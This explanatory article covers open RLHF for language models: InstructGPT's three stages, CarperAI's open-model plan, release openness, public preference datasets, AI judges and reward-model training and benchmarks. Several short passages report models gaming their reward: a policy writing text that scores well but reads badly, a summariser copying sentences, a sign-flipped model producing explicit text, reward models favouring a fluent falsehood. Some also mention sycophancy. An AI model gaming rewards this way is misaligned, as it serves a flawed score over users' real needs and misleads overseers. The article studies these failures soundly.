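# Open-source reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, and its value for research

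## What RLHF is and what "open" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 applied it to language models, where it helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the method famous. The companies that took RLHF furthest kept most of their models and data private. Since 2022, volunteers, research institutes and smaller companies have been rebuilding the data, software and trained models in public, partly so that people outside those companies can study what the training does to a model. How much an outsider can find out depends on which parts of the work a developer releases.

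### From a base model to an assistant

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer a user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model begins with George W. Bush, then continues into the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then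 stops.

Post-training is everything that happens between those two models. RLHF is one part of it and, in its standard form, has three stages. The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied RLHF to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. The training objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on different text. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, and used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some sent in by OpenAI's customers.

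In the second stage, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better. In one record from a dataset that OpenAI published in 2020, a labeller compared two summaries of a Reddit post asking for advice under Dutch law after a car crash. One, generated by a model, garbled the distance the car had slid into "2-3m damage to my car". The other, written by a person, included the poster's suspicion that the other driver had been speeding and the poster's wish for an investigation. The labeller chose the human summary and entered a confidence of 8. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields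 a number of pairs.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage, with 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model stands in for the labellers. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute, a policy trained only to maximise the score can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score as the policy drifts from its starting point. They can also collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

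The first stage, SFT, already produces a model that answers questions. Lambert's explanation for adding the last two is that SFT works token by token towards one given response, while RLHF works on whole responses and also carries information about what to avoid. Labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Those figures reflect all three stages together. A better measure of what RLHF adds is the comparison with a model that had gone through SFT alone, which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. As Ouyang and colleagues stressed, all of these results measure the preferences of a particular group of labellers, not "human values" more broadly.

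### What OpenAI released with each paper

InstructGPT was the third in a line of OpenAI papers, and the company released less with each one. The first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained the earlier model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. OpenAI's repository for the paper, *lm-human-preferences*, contains code for training the reward model and the policy, along with the human labels and some trained models. However, OpenAI had tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, while the experiments used the 774-million-parameter version. The repository now carries a notice that the code may no longer work.

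The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), focused on summarizing Reddit posts. OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons, the filtered posts, the SFT model, the reward model and the final policy. The accompanying repository, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), includes code to run these models but not to train them. A later section covers the effort to reproduce the paper.

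OpenAI's repository for *InstructGPT* (2022), the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, contains a model card (a short description of the model and its limits), sample outputs and the instructions given to labellers. It does not include the weights, the labellers' comparisons or the training code, so anyone studying the model had to use OpenAI's own interface.

### CarperAI's plan for an open InstructGPT

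In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, a new lab called CarperAI announced that it would build and release an open counterpart to InstructGPT. Louis Castricato had started the lab out of EleutherAI, a research collective that grew from a chat server and had already released large base models. According to CarperAI, EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi would train the model, the data companies Scale AI and Humanloop would help gather human feedback, and Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, would host the result. Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, put the model's size at 70 billion parameters. The partners planned to train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. Stability AI is the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

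Their main argument was that an open release would let academics and independent researchers study a state-of-the-art model. Models like InstructGPT were either available only through a company's interface or not released, "limiting their value to most academics, hobbyists, and smaller companies", and few organisations had the money and skill to make their own. CarperAI also claimed that RLHF "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias, which went beyond the evidence. Ouyang and colleagues had found roughly half as many invented facts on tasks where the answer should come from the prompt, and about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked the model to be respectful, but no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

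The scientific case is easier to see in a small repository, CarperAI's *BigModelName* (2022), where the lab collected open questions about InstructGPT. OpenAI had mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, with a weight of 27.8, to stop the model getting worse at standard language tasks. Prompting the model through an interface can't settle why OpenAI chose that weight, or how much it matters that people wrote the SFT examples. Somebody has to train the model again with the relevant component changed, and they need access to the components to do that. CarperAI created the repository on 10 October 2022 and last changed it on 8 November.

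CarperAI seems never to have released the 70-billion-parameter model. Its Hugging Face page lists fourteen models, and nothing the lab added or updated there from 2023 onwards fits the description. The lab did release trlX, a software library for RLHF; a set of summarisation models, one for each stage, around the turn of 2023; and, in April 2023, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot called StableVicuna. Stability AI, which had by then absorbed the lab, presented StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. StableVicuna started from Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA. Its SFT data combined conversations written by OpenAssistant volunteers with about 490,000 responses generated by OpenAI's closed models, so it learned to answer partly by imitating those models.

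The partners appear not to have said publicly when or why they gave up the larger model. Castricato described some of the circumstances in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, recorded in early 2024. The lab had run PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, typically with about 100 graphics processors (GPUs), and needed an "insane" number of tricks to make it work at all. It never found a good way to keep copying the changing weights from the training software to the software that generates responses. ChatGPT then drew many bloggers and hobbyists to a library designed for companies with a thousand GPUs, and Castricato left in the summer of 2023. Any of this could have ended the plan, but Castricato did not offer it as the explanation.

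### Degrees of openness

StableVicuna also shows that a model described as "open source" may be only partly open. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry covers each part of the release. The post-training datasets are documented and public, but Meta never released the dataset it used to train LLaMA. CarperAI published the weights only as differences from LLaMA's, so users had to obtain LLaMA separately and add the two together. The trlX library was public, but CarperAI did not publish the script and settings it used to train this model, and the licence forbids commercial use.

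Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, had applied the same approach to fifteen self-described open alternatives to ChatGPT as they stood in June 2023. They graded each project as open, partly open or closed on thirteen features, with separate entries for RLHF data and RLHF weights. Most projects shared source code, but at most half shared their RLHF data, none had a peer-reviewed paper, and several were wrappers around closed models. The missing data was a particular problem for RLHF research, because the comparisons were both the most expensive component to recreate and the one most often missing.

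Seven items matter most for research on RLHF. With the weights, a researcher can run the model, examine its internals and train it further. The training code records settings that papers tend to leave out. The SFT data and the preference data are evidence of what people asked of the model, and the reward model lets researchers test what the training actually rewarded, which may be different. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, especially at the end of each stage, and they let researchers compare the model before and after a stage. The licence determines who may do any of this and publish the results. The table compares four releases on these items.

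| | OpenAI's summarisation models (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | StableVicuna (2023) | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, at 1.3 billion parameters | No | As differences from LLaMA | Yes |
| Training code | No, only code to run the models | No | No, though the library is public | No |
| SFT data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Preference data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reward model | Yes | No | Not on CarperAI's page | No |
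| Intermediate checkpoints | SFT model | No | Its starting point, Vicuna | Base model only |
| Licence | OpenAI's own for the code | None; access through OpenAI's interface | Non-commercial | Meta's own, with conditions |

InstructGPT is a closed model. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct is now called open-weight, because anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download it but Meta keeps the materials used to make it. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and none of the four models meets that standard. The main current example of one that does is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, covered in a later section.

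For a student of RLHF, a fully open model is much more useful than an open-weight one, because the weights show what a model does but seldom why. OpenAI's 2019 summariser is an example. When it summarised news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new and the rest were copied from the article, while 96.7% of the sentences in human-written summaries were new. A researcher with only the weights would have found the copying within minutes, but might have blamed the algorithm or the model's small size. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) traces it to the labelling. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and picking whichever summary copied was a quick way through the work. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to match the labellers' preference for copying, which the researchers did not share.

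Researchers who have the data and code can also change them and retrain the model, though the results can be hard to interpret. Castricato told Interconnects that he had repeatedly removed a random tenth of a preference dataset, a different tenth each time, and trained a model on the rest. The resulting models behaved differently, but the differences were very hard to measure, and he saw almost no way to tell which missing comparisons had caused them.

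Money also limits what researchers can do with open models. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between releasing a component and making it accessible, using Llama 3.1 405B as one example. Running that model even at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. Fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of about forty H100s. An academic group may well learn more about RLHF from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation models of 2020, which come with their comparison data and reward model and need only a machine with an Nvidia GPU.

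## Public preference data and the tasks it covers

What a model can learn from RLHF depends heavily on the preference comparisons used to train it. The people who collect these comparisons decide where the prompts come from, which models write the responses and who judges them, and those decisions limit how other researchers can use the data.

### Making a preference dataset

Some developers ask people to write prompts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers ask a chatbot for help with any text-only task, and Anthropic released the results as HH-RLHF. Others reuse prompts from existing conversations. For the Nvidia dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of conversations with ChatGPT. Reused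 prompts reflect what real users want, but they become outdated. ShareGPT ends in April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its users kept many requests simple because models were weak then. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote prompts and viewed several models' answers side by side to find requests the models handled badly.

The responses usually come from language models. Bai and colleagues used Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues paired responses from a pool of 17 models. Lambert argues that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, because models differ in how they write. Public data rarely meets that condition for anyone except the developer who collected it. HH-RLHF, for example, records choices between responses that Anthropic's models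 wrote by early 2022, so a researcher training a different model today cannot be sure that those preferences apply to its responses.

Instructions to annotators range from a few lines to a training course. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers that a good summary of a Reddit post is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one adds information. They also gave them about 100 worked examples. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They said that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often chose responses containing web links that did not work. Wang and colleagues set stricter rules, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. They encouraged annotators to search the web but banned them from using language models.

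In its basic form, a preference record consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Bai and colleagues give an example that Anthropic's researchers wrote themselves to test reward models. The prompt asks how US presidential elections work. In the chosen response, the assistant apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The rejected response is a fluent but false explanation, supposedly from a government website, in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes; the correct figures are 538 and 270. Reward models that Anthropic had trained on its crowdworkers' choices scored the false explanation much higher. The researchers point out that the training data contained only machine-written responses, which may be part of the reason.

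In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators compare the two responses in each record on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each writes a sentence or two of explanation. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most and round their average. For example, scores of −2, −2 and −1 would become −2, meaning that the first response is better. The researchers discard a record if even one annotator finds neither response valid.

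People often disagree on these choices. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four options, so guessing would give 25%. Pairs of labellers agreed 38% of the time on which story continuation was happiest and 46% on Reddit summaries, and the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time. HelpSteer3-Preference appears much more consistent, with a score of 0.89 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing outlying scores and the records with the widest disagreement, so it partly reflects the filtering.

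Prices vary even more. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), 26 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $18 an hour and produced 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A small contract with a data company might cost $500,000 and run for six weeks, and much of the early data might be thrown away. The standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so a lab that wants to release its comparisons may have to negotiate for permission.

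### Story continuations, summaries and a reproduction

Ziegler and colleagues published some of the first human preference labels for language models in 2019. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a short passage from a book, and labellers picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on about 5,000 choices per task to the original in 88% of comparisons for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The team also trained a model using an automatic classifier that recognised positive product reviews. The model trained on human choices beat this model in 77% of comparisons, so the human choices contained information that the classifier lacked, even for a quality as simple as positivity.

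Summarisation used up to 60,000 labeller choices per task and went less well. The model mostly copied sentences, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. These figures mean little, because labellers liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated human summaries.

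Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, and in particular how they had gathered it. They collected labels continuously while the model trained, so by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. They also described a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text coherent. Because the instructions told labellers to mark down sexually explicit continuations, the model learned to write only those while the researchers were asleep.

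The released labels made it possible to repeat part of this work. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a new implementation whose learning curves on the two style tasks nearly match those of OpenAI's code. To run the original code for comparison, the team had to substitute similar data for some of OpenAI's text, which had become corrupted or lost, and use a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type and memory size. The work also showed that some small implementation choices matter. For example, OpenAI's code divides the model's raw output scores by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. In an informal test without that step, the policy drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse.

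Matching curves are good evidence that the new code does what the old code did, but finding out whether labellers would still prefer the results 88% of the time would require new labellers.

### Dialogue, general instructions and public votes

HH-RLHF extended preference data to open conversation. At each turn a crowdworker saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply, which made it easier to explore bad behaviour. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness.

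Bai and colleagues came to regret the harmlessness design. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the data showed the model's replies becoming more harmful and seldom showed it recovering. They believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. Another limitation is that, at one stage, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data. HH-RLHF is still among the most widely used preference datasets, and *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a paper on a newer alignment method, uses its standard split of 161,000 training and 8,550 test examples.

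OpenAssistant relied on volunteers to write both the prompts and the assistant's replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form trees, each beginning with a prompt. Several people reply to the prompt, others rank the replies, and any reply can lead to further branches. However, only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees are complete, and most of the rest consist of a single prompt. English and Spanish dominate, a small group of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the text, and most of the 270 contributors who answered a survey were men.

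The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) needed no labellers. It infers 385,000 preferences from votes in 18 Reddit communities, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a raw score is a poor guide to quality. SHP therefore counts a comment as preferred when it was posted later than the other comment and still scored higher. The method is cheap and people wrote all the text, but nobody asked the voters which answer was more helpful, and people also upvote comments for other reasons.

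Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a preference dataset for general instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human judges. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, gave each to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 score the responses. They included strong and weak models from the same families to stop the reward model from associating one style of writing with quality. The dataset has about 340,000 pairs of responses, at least twice as many as any other preference dataset they compared.

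HelpSteer3-Preference covers similar tasks and uses human judges. Nearly half of its 40,476 records are general requests, and the rest cover science, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. The strength of the recorded preferences may depend on which vendor supplied the annotators. Those from Scale AI mostly expressed clear preferences, while those from Translated, who handled the non-English conversations, leaned towards ties and slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

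Public chat arenas collect preferences as a by-product of ranking models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best known, Chatbot Arena, where volunteers talk to two anonymous models and vote for one. Volunteers write their own prompts and the models are recent, so the data does not become outdated the way fixed datasets do. But anyone can take part, so the votes represent people who enjoy comparing chatbots.

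### The newest human datasets

Most of these datasets reduce several opinions to one label. Wang and colleagues discard the records with the widest disagreement, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something. Several releases from 2025 onwards treat disagreement as information worth keeping. Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2 gave only average scores at first, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that Nvidia has since added individual scores. With averages alone, a model can receive as much reward for a decisive answer on a question that divides people as on one where they all agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) goes further with Infinity-Chat, which has many people rate the same responses to open-ended questions, whereas typical datasets have about three annotators per item.

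Meta's Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is the largest of the recent human datasets. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned $28 to $90 an hour. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

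Its most useful addition is probably the range of values in its responses. In a separate survey of 15,000 people across the same countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they preferred answers stressing security or self-expression. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. If someone wants a religious answer to a question about grief and all four options are secular, a dataset can't record what that person wanted. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values.

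The researchers tested the idea on prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset from a project begun at the University of Oxford. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses barely moved towards a chosen set of values, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses, they beat the original models around 70–90% of the time. An AI judge made both the training choices and the final assessments, so the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether real users liked the result.

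| Dataset | Task | Size | Source of labels | Date | Licence or availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues' labels | Story continuation, summaries | Up to 60,000 choices per task | Scale AI labellers | 2019 | Partly public |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Reddit summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Hired labellers | 2020 | Public |
| SHP | Answers on Reddit | 385,000 pairs | Reddit votes | 2022 | Public |
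| HH-RLHF | Helpful and harmless dialogue | 169,352 comparisons | 115 crowdworkers | 2022 | MIT |
| OpenAssistant | Assistant conversations | 17,966 pairs | Volunteers | 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | 2023 | Public; OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use |
| PRISM | Conversations about values | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 paid participants | 2024 | Public |
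| HelpSteer3-Preference | General, science, code, multilingual | 40,476 records | Over 6,400 annotators | 2025 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Community Alignment | Everyday requests in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 annotators | 2025 | Public |

### Which tasks suit RLHF

For nearly all the tasks in the table, people have strong intuitions about quality that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as a rule, a feature Bai and colleagues identified. Most readers can say which of two stories they enjoyed more, for example, though nobody has a formula for an engaging one. Choosing between responses is also much easier than writing a good one from scratch. Comparisons are more reliable than ratings, too. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, good labellers used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the model improved.

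A task can meet the first condition and still cause problems if the comparison is difficult. A labeller comparing four flawed summaries has to weigh an omission against an error, and careful people will weigh them differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong instead, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults exist. Factual accuracy is a different problem, because a response can win by sounding right when the judge doesn't check it, as the election example and the dead web links both show.

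In mathematics and much of programming, a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests. Developers have therefore moved much of this work to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses the result of the check as the reward. There is little point in training a reward model to guess at answers that someone has already worked out. Cui and colleagues found early signs that an AI judge can be unreliable on such tasks. GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about how the team's model compared with its rivals on reasoning tasks, so the team asked an expert to work out the correct answers. The expert's results closely matched the human verdicts and suggested that GPT-4 had underrated the model.

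Some tasks can be checked only in part. HelpSteer3-Preference still includes 8,857 comparisons of code, partly because its annotators considered whether the code was readable and well commented, which tests don't measure. Lambert describes a newer compromise, in which one language model writes a checklist for each prompt and another scores responses against it. If the prompt asks for objects for a museum exhibition, the checklist might require exactly five, each from a different culture. Those requirements can be checked, but a model still has to judge whether the descriptions are intriguing.

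### AI judges in place of people

Cost is the obvious reason to use an AI judge. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs at least a dollar from a person and under a cent from a leading model. At those prices, 40,000 comparisons would cost at least $40,000 from people and less than $400 from a model, and the model could redo them all whenever the instructions changed. Some recent recipes skip the judge too, and assume that a strong model's response is better than a weak model's.

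Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it a written standard for each score and had it give a reason for each decision. They then compared its judgements with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time.

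In a second, more persuasive test, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled datasets, then measured how well each predicted human choices. The human data raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on those same three datasets. The human labels added practically nothing when predicting the choices of a new group of people. On a fourth dataset, which neither model had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without them and 65.2% with them.

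These results support the view that AI labels suffice, at least for general chat. A chatbot that Cui and colleagues trained with the reward model also supports it. Its average win rate against OpenAI's models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 was the judge there too, so they had people assess a sample. The overall averages were close, at 64.3% from people and 67.3% from GPT-4, but this was partly luck, because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-4 gave the chatbot a 61% win rate on one set of prompts where people gave it 46%, and 57% on another where people gave it 68%.

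Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. A reward model can average out random mistakes over thousands of examples, but it will learn a consistent mistake as if it were a preference. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. *Artificial Hivemind* found that AI judges and reward models tracked human ratings less well when two responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Human labels can also be badly biased, as in 2019, when labellers rewarded copying consistently enough that a model learned to copy.

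The opposing view is that open RLHF now contains very little human feedback. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. (OpenAI's summarisation models of 2020 come close, but they perform only one task.) Academic studies often find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies treat their human data as a major advantage. Wang and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models to use as judges. This suggests that human feedback is still valuable, though the companies may be paying for expertise in difficult subjects rather than for opinions about everyday chat. Lambert also cites work in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

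AI labels are probably good enough for much research on training methods. Someone comparing two algorithms can train both on the same labels and will usually learn which one fits the labels better. But AI labels are a poor basis for studying how human judgement shapes a model. If a model trained on UltraFeedback flatters its users, the cause might be a human weakness for flattery that GPT-4 reproduces, or a bias specific to GPT-4. Researchers can't tell which from the dataset, because it contains no human choices.

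## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A preference dataset covers only the responses that its annotators compared. A reward model has to generalise from those comparisons to the new responses that the policy writes during training.

### From a choice to a number

The usual method assumes that every response has an underlying score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more often people choose the higher-scoring response. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula in 1952, and chess ratings rest on much the same idea. For two responses, A and B, to one prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

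P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability that A wins is 0.73.

Training has to find scores that fit the choices. It does so by reducing a loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

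loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. In both cases training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the other. The strength of this push is one minus the probability the model gave the chosen response, so it is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the push vanishes once the model confidently favours the chosen response, so training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. Wrongly labelled pairs also produce a strong push, which is one reason careless labelling does damage.

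The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so zero has no special meaning. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training never compares responses to different prompts. A model could add 5 to the score of every response about cooking and fit the data equally well. If a recipe scores 3 and some tax advice scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

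The size of a score gap also depends on the dataset. If 73% of labellers prefer one response to another, the best-fitting gap is 1, and if 95% do, it is about 2.9. Consistent labellers therefore produce larger gaps than inconsistent ones for the same difference in quality. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored the same responses with many public reward models and found very different ranges, few of them centred near zero. To pool results across prompts, researchers can first subtract each prompt's average score, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does.

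*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the formula does not allow for ties and assumes that preferences are consistent. Suppose labellers prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. No three scores can reproduce those choices. The formula also ignores how strongly people preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss, so that the model had to score the responses further apart when one was clearly better. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished.

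### Building the model

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its output layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with one that produces a single number. They run the prompt and response through the model together and read the number at the final token, the only position with information from the whole response. They then train the model on preference pairs with the loss above. Lambert's textbook implements this loss in one line of code.

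Public reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Developers usually train on the data only once, since repeated passes can make the model memorise particular pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Scattering those pairs through the training data also led to overfitting, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

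Other designs include outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to judge responses, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. Such a judge can explain its decisions, but it has to generate text each time, while a standard reward model needs only a single forward pass.

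### How reward models are tested

The simplest way to test a reward model is to hold back some pairs from training and count how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. On older human datasets, such as HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summary comparisons, this test is of little use for judging the best models. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on these datasets at 60–70%, because the labellers disagreed so often.

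Their benchmark, RewardBench, uses 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason. Some pairs contain working code and the same code with a bug, sometimes differing by only a token or two. Others test whether a model favours refusing a dangerous request, or can tell an answer to the question from a polished answer to a slightly different one. Guessing would score 50%. ArmoRM, the strongest open model in the paper, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on the trick questions. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, most of the top models scored 60–70% overall when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and the leaders passed 90% within months.

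The rise in RewardBench scores was less impressive than it looked. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that going from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably improve scores on newer tests. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some of the training data also overlapped with RewardBench. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the company Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from one of its datasets for that reason.

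*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A sixth category has questions with several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

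Malik and colleagues then tested how well these benchmark scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores.

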